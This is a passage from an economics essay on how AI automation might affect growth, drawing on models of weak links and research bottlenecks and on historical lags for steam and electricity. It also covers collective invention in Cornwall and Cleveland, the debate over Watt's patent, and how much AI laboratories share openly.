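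Official statistics supplied the figures for output, capital, labour and income, but no agency records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks that each industry has always needed and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. The automated share for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

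They also assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks that people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as complex calculation, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, baseline growth could have been higher and automation's contribution smaller.

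Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

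### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited but nothing else changed. If software accounts for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American output. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making software infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%. The gain would be only 0.9% with σ at 0.3, the main value in Jones and Tonetti's March draft, and 6% with σ at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% with σ at 0.3.

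They support a low σ with evidence on computers. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share has since fallen to 3.0% because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

The calculation leaves out any effect of software on research, and it holds the inputs to every other task fixed. This second assumption matters little for software but a great deal for wider automation, because in effect it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be nearly 80% instead of 19%. The gap is wider still if AI makes 90% of tasks free:

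| Elasticity | Displaced workers add nothing elsewhere | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The last figure matches the hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. So two economists could agree that AI will do 90% of tasks and that tasks substitute poorly for one another, but still disagree about the size of the gain by a factor of nearly forty.

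### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti's full model adds research. Automation produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950. In the fast scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. The estimates have changed with each version, and the newest are in the slides for Charles Jones's May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

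| Version | Slow scenario: income above trend in 2040 | Slow scenario: income above trend in 2060 | Fast scenario: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

In the slow scenario, annual growth rises only from 2% to about 2.3% by 2040. This scenario falls just short of the threshold for explosive growth, so in the March version growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. In that version's fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

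The calendar dates in the fast scenario need care because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7% in the May version, and actual growth that year was not that high. If the same process started in 2026, growth would reach 13% around 2046.

AI could do harm quickly even if its economic gains come slowly. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones (2026) argues that weak links may make the risks of AI arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great harm without automating anything else.

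### Bottlenecks in research

Laboratories also have weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them relative to its cost, and how well tasks substitute for one another.

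Roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, and the model treats these as machines. If they became infinitely productive and σ were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only 1.5 times for the same share and σ. The speedup is larger in the model because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that are still slow. But AI cannot replace a telescope or a particle accelerator. If only half of the machines' tasks suit AI, making those infinitely productive would speed up research by just 44%.

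Automating human tasks has a much larger effect. The table shows the maximum speed-up, which would occur if machines became infinitely good at everything they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Greatest speed-up if σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,375 times |

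With σ at 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about ten times. The share of tasks AI can do matters more here than how well it does them, which counts against forecasts based on AI's performance in a few difficult subjects.

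The value of 0.5 comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was typical. They compared teams of people, so the result may not hold for teams that include AI. The right value also varies with the work. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all of the tasks are thinking, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously, but drug developers must wait for results from cells, animals and patients. Just as slow tasks can hold back a field, slow fields could hold back the economy, since overall growth depends on progress in many kinds of production. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

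Within a single laboratory, faster thinking can move the bottleneck without removing it. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses more quickly but testing still depends on equipment or patients, untested hypotheses pile up, as yarn does when spinners outpace weavers. The extra hypotheses still have some value, because scientists can test the most promising ones first.

### Whether automation can reach the weak links

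In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts largely to disagreement about weak links. Both groups could accept that tasks substitute poorly for one another, meaning that σ is low. But a low σ holds growth back only while some necessary tasks improve slowly, and the optimists expect AI to take over those tasks too.

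Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this argument in response to Jones and Tonetti, who suggest that for several decades people will still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergartens and helping patients with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The hand weavers are a precedent, because mechanized spinning made their work scarce and well paid before the power loom took it over.

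Jones and Tonetti's results support part of this reply. Their March draft uses a σ of 0.3 in both scenarios, yet growth explodes in the fast one, so quick enough automation overcomes poor substitution. The rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks matters most. By their estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. That share would take about 170 years to fall to 1% at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and about 70 years at 4%, roughly the computer industry's rate. In the full model the rate rises over time, which shortens these times. To reach 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 16% of the remaining tasks every year, and about 34% to reach it by 2030.

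The American record shows no rates close to those, but it may be a poor guide. It covers machines that each did a narrow job, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor argues that AI can now carry what it learns from one task to another, and points to the rapid growth in the time horizons METR measures. Tadepalli's estimate implies that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research every few months.

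However, time horizons measure work done at a computer, and many of Jones and Tonetti's examples are physical tasks. Bayesian Investor considers robot software nearly good enough and expects ordinary engineering to solve the hardware problems by about 2030. Even if that is right, growth of 30% by 2040 would also require a boom in robot production, since the number of industrial robots in use grew by only 9% in 2024.

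The two sides also differ over which tasks are necessary. Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care may resist automation but does not think industrial expansion depends on it. Making steel or computer chips does not, but GDP also includes spending on care, teaching and live entertainment. If people spent most of their extra income on services they want other people to provide, manufacturing output could grow explosively while GDP grew much more slowly.

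Replacing human labour would not remove every limit either. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links remaining after 2030 to be things like energy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds land, natural resources, and the time organizations and governments need to change. Robots could ease the energy limit by helping to build power stations faster, but they could not create more land.

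## Estimating the delay between invention and output

Organizations took decades to adapt their work to earlier technologies. Economists call this delay a diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first use and its widespread use or measurable effect on output. It differs from the centuries-long gap between early science and fast growth, when there was much less technology to adopt.

Estimates of the lag vary partly because writers measure it between different events. Watt's steam engine was invented around 1765, entered commercial use around 1776 and became widespread around 1830, and productivity growth clearly rose around 1850. A writer can therefore choose a lag of about 11 years, from invention to first commercial use, or about 85 years, from invention to the rise in productivity growth.

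Steam and electricity are the usual precedents for AI because both were general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and lead to further inventions.

### Why Watt's engine added so little at first

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to annual growth in British output per worker. For stationary engines, which drained mines and drove mills, the calculation is roughly

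contribution = steam's share of income × growth of steam power per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP.

The first term is the gain from having more engines, and the second is the gain from each unit of power costing less. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from engines was only about 0.1% of national income. The first term is 0.001 × 4.3, or about 0.004 percentage points a year. Cheaper power saved 0.2% of GDP over the forty years, which adds another 0.005 points a year. At the combined rate of about 0.01 points a year, steam would have raised output per worker by 1% in a century.

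| Period | Growth of steam power per worker (% a year) | Engines' share of income | Growth from engines (points a year) | Growth from railways (points a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.4% | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

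Steam power spread at a similar pace throughout. Its contribution grew because engines' share of income rose 22-fold.

That share stayed small for so long mainly because steam was expensive. In a Manchester textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so many owners had good reason to keep their waterwheels. The cost fell to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Watt's low-pressure engines burned about two and a half times as much coal for the same power as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure engines early because coal was very expensive there, but the engines were not profitable in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s.

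Much of the delay between steam's invention and its effect on output was therefore a wait for better engines, so forecasters should not attribute all of it to slow adoption. AI is improving much faster than steam did. Productivity in supplying steam power grew fastest between 1850 and 1870, at 3.5% a year, whereas the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has recently fallen by about two-thirds a year.

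Crafts gives the lag as about 80 years, from Watt's patent of 1769 to the start of steam's strongest period, 1850–1870. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the invention, at the end of that period. Both figures include railways, which supplied more than two-thirds of steam's contribution in those years. The contribution of stationary engines alone was largest after 1870.

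These estimates leave out any gains from engines in other industries for which the engines' owners were not paid. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards, when steadier engines and steamships encouraged industry to concentrate and specialize. Including them would make the delay look longer.

### Electric motors and redesigned factories

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) covers what American manufacturers did over the next half-century.

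In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were running. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts.

During the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and made the shafts unnecessary.

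| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

The table combines all three arrangements. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on each, but Devine infers from engineering journals, machine designs and the growth of power companies that unit drive became the most common of the three only around the 1920s.

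The arrangement mattered much more than the source of power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up no more than about 3% of production costs, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of costs. With electric drive, manufacturers often reported 20–30% more output from the same space, machines and workers. Those reports come from a 1901 summary by F. B. Crocker, a professor who had co-founded a motor manufacturer, so they may overstate the gains. Once the shafts were gone, managers could place machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could carry materials between them. Workers could control each machine's speed more precisely, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a whole floor.

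Unit drive was expensive to install because its motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of those for group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. The real price of electricity from power companies fell substantially only after 1914–1917, and high investment in the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants around electricity.

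The productivity gain was large when it came. TFP in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. By Devine's figures, output rose 64% over those ten years with 5% fewer hours worked and only 8% more capital. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the rise in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The United States ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. But output per unit of capital also rose, when it should have fallen if higher wages had simply led firms to replace workers with machines. David and Wright found that it rose more in industries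 that electrified more. Even so, TFP rose only 22% in the whole private economy over the decade, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

Economists often contrast electricity's lag of about 40 years, counted from the first commercial power stations, with steam's 80, counted from a patent. Counting both from first commercial use gives about 37 years for electricity and 74 for steam, so the lag still halved.

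### Whether lags have shortened

Two technologies are too few to establish a trend. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Records rarely give the date of first use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use tends to climb steeply at first and then level off, so a curve that is still steep implies recent adoption. An earlier version of the paper (2008) estimated that the delay between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The delay shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so it began shrinking long before the internet.

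The average lag cannot keep falling by 4.3 years per decade for long. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, dates electricity to 1882 and puts its average lag at 49 years. At that rate of decline, the lag would reach zero for inventions made around 1996.

Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies and found average lags of 56 years for solar power, 37 for electric cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and only 2 for 4G mobile networks. As with steam and electricity, these lags are measured from different starting points. The lag for solar starts with a laboratory cell in 1954 and the one for electric cars with a prototype in 1973, but the one for 4G starts with its commercial launch in 2009. The 4G data also count everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it. And because the data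 end in 2023, a technology launched in 2009 could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years. Lags have probably shortened, but by less than the figures for mobile networks suggest.

A short lag also shows only that use began early. Fink and colleagues separately estimate how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, and cars only about 24%. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones reached developing economies sooner after invention, but the gap in intensity of use was wider.

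### What AI users and national statistics show so far

The same distinction matters for AI within a rich country. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64, or about 80 million people, were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI had spread faster overall than personal computers or the internet, but at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

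Firms reported much less use than their workers did. In a US Census Bureau survey, about 4% of firms said in autumn 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10% said so in the summer of 2025. The gap exists partly because an employee may use a chatbot to draft emails without the firm counting this as production, and partly because adopting AI takes firms longer. A person can try a chatbot in an evening, while an insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to old databases and retrain staff.

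Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI was saving 1.4% of all American working hours. If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, productivity would have risen by 1.4%. Spread over two years, that is 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish reliably from normal variation in national productivity growth. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared Danish workers' reports with administrative records. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but AI had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

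These surveys predate the capable agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of the order in which AI's effects appear than of their present size. The survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity is consistent with that order. A few organizations, such as OpenAI, already use AI far more intensively.

A simple calculation shows why intensity will matter more from here:

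national gain = share of workers using AI × share of their work it affects × gain on that work.

If 40% of workers use AI for 10% of their work and become 30% more productive at it, national productivity rises by about 1.2%. Doubling the number of users raises the gain to 2.4%, while extending AI to 60% of the original users' work raises it to 7.2%. The number of users cannot rise much further once most people have access, but firms can still redesign work so that AI does more of it.

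### How quickly firms can redesign work

One can argue for slow diffusion without doubting the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on people and organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they argued that use lags decades behind invention in some safety-critical fields.

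Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials take years. They start from this constraint and ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could speed up testing. On this view the lag depends partly on policy, so citing them for a fixed delay of several decades would be a misreading.

The case for a shorter delay starts with the fact that an office can use AI on the networks, computers and phones it already has, whereas a factory owner who wanted unit drive needed wiring, motors, new machine tools and often a new building. Digital technology has also affected productivity sooner than steam did. According to the figures Crafts compares, computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001.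 Steam's largest contribution was 0.38 points a year. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but cannot do the same for steam engines, though by Crafts's rough estimate this difference accounts for less than 0.2 points of the gap.

AI may also help with the redesign. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free, because the gains from electric drive depended on applying it well. Unlike a motor, an AI system could help plan its own installation. It could trace how a claim moves through an insurer's office, write the software that links the databases and test a new process on old claims.

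How much this shortens the lag depends on whether AI is good at such open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Reorganizing a company is largely open-ended, since it may take months to find out that a plan is bad. If the gap persists, AI will speed up the programming more than the planning.

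Firms that start from scratch can avoid much of the problem, just as new factories were the easiest to build around unit drive. Suppose firms designed around AI produce 1% of an industry's output today. They will reach half of the industry in about 11 years if their share doubles every two years, and in about 28 years if it doubles every five. Software companies could plausibly grow at the faster rate. Hospitals and banks are more likely to grow at the slower one, because newcomers need licences and the trust of customers.

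### One forecast with three lags

Suppose output per person would grow by 2% a year without the AI available at the end of 2026, and that this AI will eventually raise it to 50% above that path. The gain could build up evenly over the lag, or it could begin only after the lag has passed and then arrive over ten years. The table shows both patterns. Factory electrification was closer to the second.

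| Lag | Annual growth if the gain builds evenly | Gain by the end of 2041 | Years of fast growth if the gain comes after the lag | Gain by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.6% | 50% | 2032–2041 | 50% |
| 15 years | 4.8% | 50% | 2042–2051 | None |
| 40 years | 3.0% | 16% | 2067–2076 | None |

A longer lag means slower growth if the gain builds evenly over that time. If the gain comes after the lag, annual growth is 6.2% during the fast decade in all three cases, and only the dates change. Two forecasters could therefore agree on AI's eventual effect and on how fast growth will become, yet disagree by 35 years about when the fast decade will happen.

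Testing the two patterns also requires different evidence. Weak productivity figures by 2029 would clearly count against a forecast that growth will average 10.6% from 2027 to 2031. But if the gain comes after the lag, all three forecasts predict ordinary 2% growth until the end of 2031, so weak figures before then would not show which is right.

New investment can give an earlier signal than national totals. In 1926 a General Electric engineer observed that most newly installed equipment seemed to use unit drive, with a motor for each machine, while many existing factories still used group drive, with one motor for several machines. The equivalent signal for AI would be new firms and rebuilt departments needing far fewer hours of work per claim settled or product designed. If even they need about as many hours as older competitors, growth in the number of AI users is a poor reason to expect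 a short lag.

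## Judging the effects of open knowledge and secrecy

Watt's engine needed decades of improvement before it was profitable to use in most textile mills. How fast such improvements come depends partly on how many people can inspect an invention and are free to change it. But inventors who expect rivals to copy their work may not pay to develop it.

Suppose ten firms each find a different 1% improvement every year. If they keep their discoveries secret, each firm becomes about 10% more productive over ten years. If they share everything, each becomes 2.7 times as productive. If the fear of copying halved the size of every improvement, sharing would still raise productivity by about 65%. Sharing does worse only when research is so expensive that hardly any firm will do it without protection from copying.

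In the idea production function, sharing raises δ, because the same research yields more, while protection raises research effort. If sharing doubles δ, research effort would have to fall by half to cancel the gain when λ is 1, and by three-quarters when λ is 0.5.

### Credit and secrecy in the Republic of Letters

The Republic of Letters was the network of early modern European scholars who exchanged findings through letters, books and, from 1665, scientific journals. They competed for credit more than for money, and credit usually went to whoever published first. Robert Boyle read about Guericke's vacuum pump in a book, and his assistant Robert Hooke built him a better one. Papin later worked for Boyle too, so open publication helped connect the first vacuum pump to the first steam engines.

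The wish for credit could also encourage secrecy. In 1676 Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had it first without revealing it, and he explained it only two years later. Craftsmen had stronger reasons for secrecy because they lived by selling their work. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, kept the design of their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century.

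### Cleveland's blast furnaces

Some firms shared their methods with direct competitors. Allen (1983) named this practice "collective invention" in his paper of that title. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875.

A firm that built a furnace with a new design told its rivals, and even companies thinking of entering the industry, how well it worked. Engineers presented the details at meetings and published them in journals, and the firms did not patent them. The next firm to build a furnace could take the changes that had worked a little further. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes saved fuel.

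Nuvolari's *Open source software development* lists the three conditions that Allen thought made this possible. No theory could predict how a taller furnace would perform, so each one was an expensive experiment that everyone could learn from. Independent engineers designed the furnaces, and publishing a success helped them win the next job. Most ironmasters also owned local ore mines or mining rights, and their ore became more valuable when any furnace in the district became more efficient.

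Cleveland's firms spent little on research. They learned from furnaces they were building anyway, so progress depended on continued investment.

### Cornwall's pumping engines

Cornwall's copper and tin mines needed engines to pump out water, but the coal for them had to come by sea from Wales. Mine owners therefore closely watched an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

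*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari 2001) reports that Boulton and Watt charged mines a yearly royalty for their more efficient engine, equal to a third of what each mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. Suppose a mine would have burned £1,000 of coal in Smeaton's best Newcomen engine. With a later Watt engine, it would burn about £364 of coal, pay a royalty of £212, and still save £424. Mine owners nevertheless came to resent the royalty, partly because it was highest in winter, when the mines pumped the most water and produced the least ore.

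The royalties ended when Watt's patent expired in 1800, but for about a decade the owners enjoyed the saving and neglected maintenance, and the engines did not improve. In 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design, operation and duty of engines each month, to spread the best methods and make engineers compete. The following year Richard Trevithick built an engine that combined high-pressure steam with a condenser. He did not patent it, and it became the standard Cornish design.

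| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Smeaton's best Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's early and later engines | 18 and 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1821 and 1844 | 28 and over 50 |
| Best Cornish engine, 1821 and 1844 | 47 and over 100 |

Average duty rose by at least 2.5% a year between 1821 and 1844, so the same pumping took about 44% less coal. Smeaton's engine had turned about 1% of the coal's energy into useful work, which implies about 10% for the best Cornish engines. The gains came from many small changes, including higher pressures, larger boilers and better insulation. An engineer writing in 1844 found it hard to say who had made each change.

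The timing suggests that the *Reporter* helped, but it does not isolate its effect, because high-pressure engines arrived at almost the same time and the growing mines were installing many new engines in which to try out changes. Sharing did not prevent diminishing returns. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* dates the rapid gains to about 1811–1846, after which further improvement became harder.

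Nuvolari's other evidence comes from patents. Counting the engineer Arthur Woolf's patents, Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam-engine patents between 1698 and 1812 but only 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when it led the world in steam engineering. He concludes that Cornish engineers had come to prefer sharing. However, the number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, so Cornwall's share shrank mainly because its engineers did not take part in a nearly eightfold national increase.

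Individual cases support Nuvolari's reading better. Woolf patented an engine and offered it to Cornish mines for a share of the coal savings, but most waited to use it until the patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823. The preference for unpatented designs also had a drawback. In the early 1840s, other mines avoided the second-best engine in the *Reporter*, designed by James Sims, because it was patented.

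Cornish investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district became more efficient. Engineers worked for one mine after another and used the published results to advertise their skill.

Publishing the Cornish engine figures did not persuade everyone. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the figures must be wrong. Many Lancashire engineers also dismissed them. Lancashire's cheap coal gave its mill owners less reason to check, but the episode shows that readers may also reject accurate data when they have no theory to explain it.

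### Why rivals could afford to share

Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain why firms can share technology without losing profits. Suppose cloth costs 10 cents a yard to make on a handloom and 6 cents on a power loom. While there are too few power looms to supply everyone, the price stays near 10 cents because some cloth must still be woven by hand. A power-loom mill that cuts its cost to 5 cents then earns 5 cents a yard even if it shares its method with other mills, and they may offer useful ideas in return. Once power looms supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to about 6 cents, and the mill keeps its 1-cent advantage only while its method stays secret.

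American power weaving followed this pattern. Mills shared loom designs widely from 1817 until about 1833, by which time power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth. By 1835 a power loom needed 79% less labour per yard than a handloom. Loom patents then increased sharply, and free sharing of designs largely ended.

American steelmakers combined patents with sharing technical knowledge. From 1866 the owners of the main patents on the Bessemer process, a fast way of making steel, licensed them together. Licensees received plans and training, and had to open their own plants to the group. Between 1867 and 1877 the price of a ton of steel rail, after subtracting the cost of pig iron, fell from $122 to $27. The group then stopped admitting new members, just as steel rails were overtaking iron ones.

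Cornwall fits the explanation less well. It produced about 70% of the world's copper in the 1810s, so its mines could lower the price by producing more, though the number of good sites limited how much they could increase output.

### Whether Watt's patent delayed improvement

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that Watt's patent held back steam power. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, they point out that few engines went into use during Watt's monopoly and that many innovations appeared soon after it ended. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) reports their conclusion that the patent and Boulton and Watt's legal tactics delayed the Industrial Revolution "by a couple of decades".

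Cornwall provides the best evidence for part of this. In 1781, Jonathan Hornblower built an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders. According to Nuvolari, Boulton and Watt refused to license their separate condenser and obstructed the engine's development. Nuvolari reads their patent as covering every engine with a separate condenser, and even every engine in which steam itself did the work. The courts upheld the patent in 1799.

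Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, blame the late arrival of high-pressure steam on causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread fear that such engines were too dangerous. They add that the patent may even have hastened the change, because it gave Watt's rivals a reason to build engines that release high-pressure steam into the air and so need no condenser. They also argue that the law at the time did not allow patents on general ideas, which would make the patent narrower than Nuvolari believes.

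The two sides even disagree about whether Boulton and Watt would license their invention. Drawing on new archival material, *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* describes them as reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to let others use it. The patent also helped Watt raise money from Boulton, without which there might have been no Watt engine for others to improve.

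The patent probably slowed some improvements in Cornwall, but it is much harder to believe that it delayed the whole Industrial Revolution by decades. Steam added so little to growth before 1800 that even doubling its contribution would have made almost no difference. The patent could have caused a large delay only if it also held back the high-pressure engines and railways of later decades, and that claim has the least support. The lack of progress in the decade after 1800 also counts against it, since Cornish engines began to improve only after the mines started sharing results and Trevithick introduced his design.

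### What a drawing leaves out

In 1815, Britain still restricted machinery exports and banned skilled workers from emigrating. That year William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile machinery in Scotland, reached New England. He built the power loom that came to dominate the American cotton industry and sold the drawings for $10. But he could not get the loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how.

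The Boston Manufacturing Company offered licences to its loom patents, but buyers also needed a skilled machine shop. The company earned three times as much from a few complete packages that included practical know-how as it did from licences for patents alone. The emigration ban therefore targeted valuable know-how.

### What AI laboratories share

AI developers can release some of their knowledge and keep the rest secret. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

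| What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the finished model | Use it and study its answers | The weights and the method of building it |
| A research paper | Try the published method | Unreported failures, exact settings and often the computing |
| Model weights | Run, inspect and modify the model | The data and process that produced it |
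| Training data | See what the model learned from and train another | The training method and computing |
| Training software | Repeat or change the process | The data, the computing and experience of large training runs |
| Practical know-how | Diagnose failed runs and choose better experiments | The computing and often the data |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on its training. It withheld the training data and code, and the company Hugging Face soon started a public project to reconstruct them. That November, the nonprofit Ai2 published the weights, data and code of its Olmo 3 models. This release is closer to what Cornwall's engineers had, because outsiders could trace a result back to the choices behind it.

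Leading laboratories have moved towards secrecy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategic. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers were especially secretive about training data and computing. The researchers had revised the questions and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 2026 figures on its own use of AI agents are a partial exception, because they describe how much work the agents do but not how OpenAI builds them.

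Open-weight models spread widely over the same period. Alibaba reported that by April 2025 developers had downloaded its Qwen models more than 300 million times and made over 100,000 modified versions. The modified versions are better evidence of shared improvement than the downloads, though many probably involved only minor changes. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

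Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation partly fits this. A laboratory has less reason to share once its main competitors are other laboratories with similar models. Sharing makes more sense for a company that earns its money from another business. Alibaba, for example, also sells cloud computing, much as Cleveland's ironmasters also owned ore.

Open publication is useful only if people build on what they read. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker argues that AI will produce lasting growth in science only if researchers also share data, failures and surprising results. The essay cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6% and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive already, but the figures suggest that the number of papers is a poor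 measure of shared progress.

### How openness and secrecy affect speed

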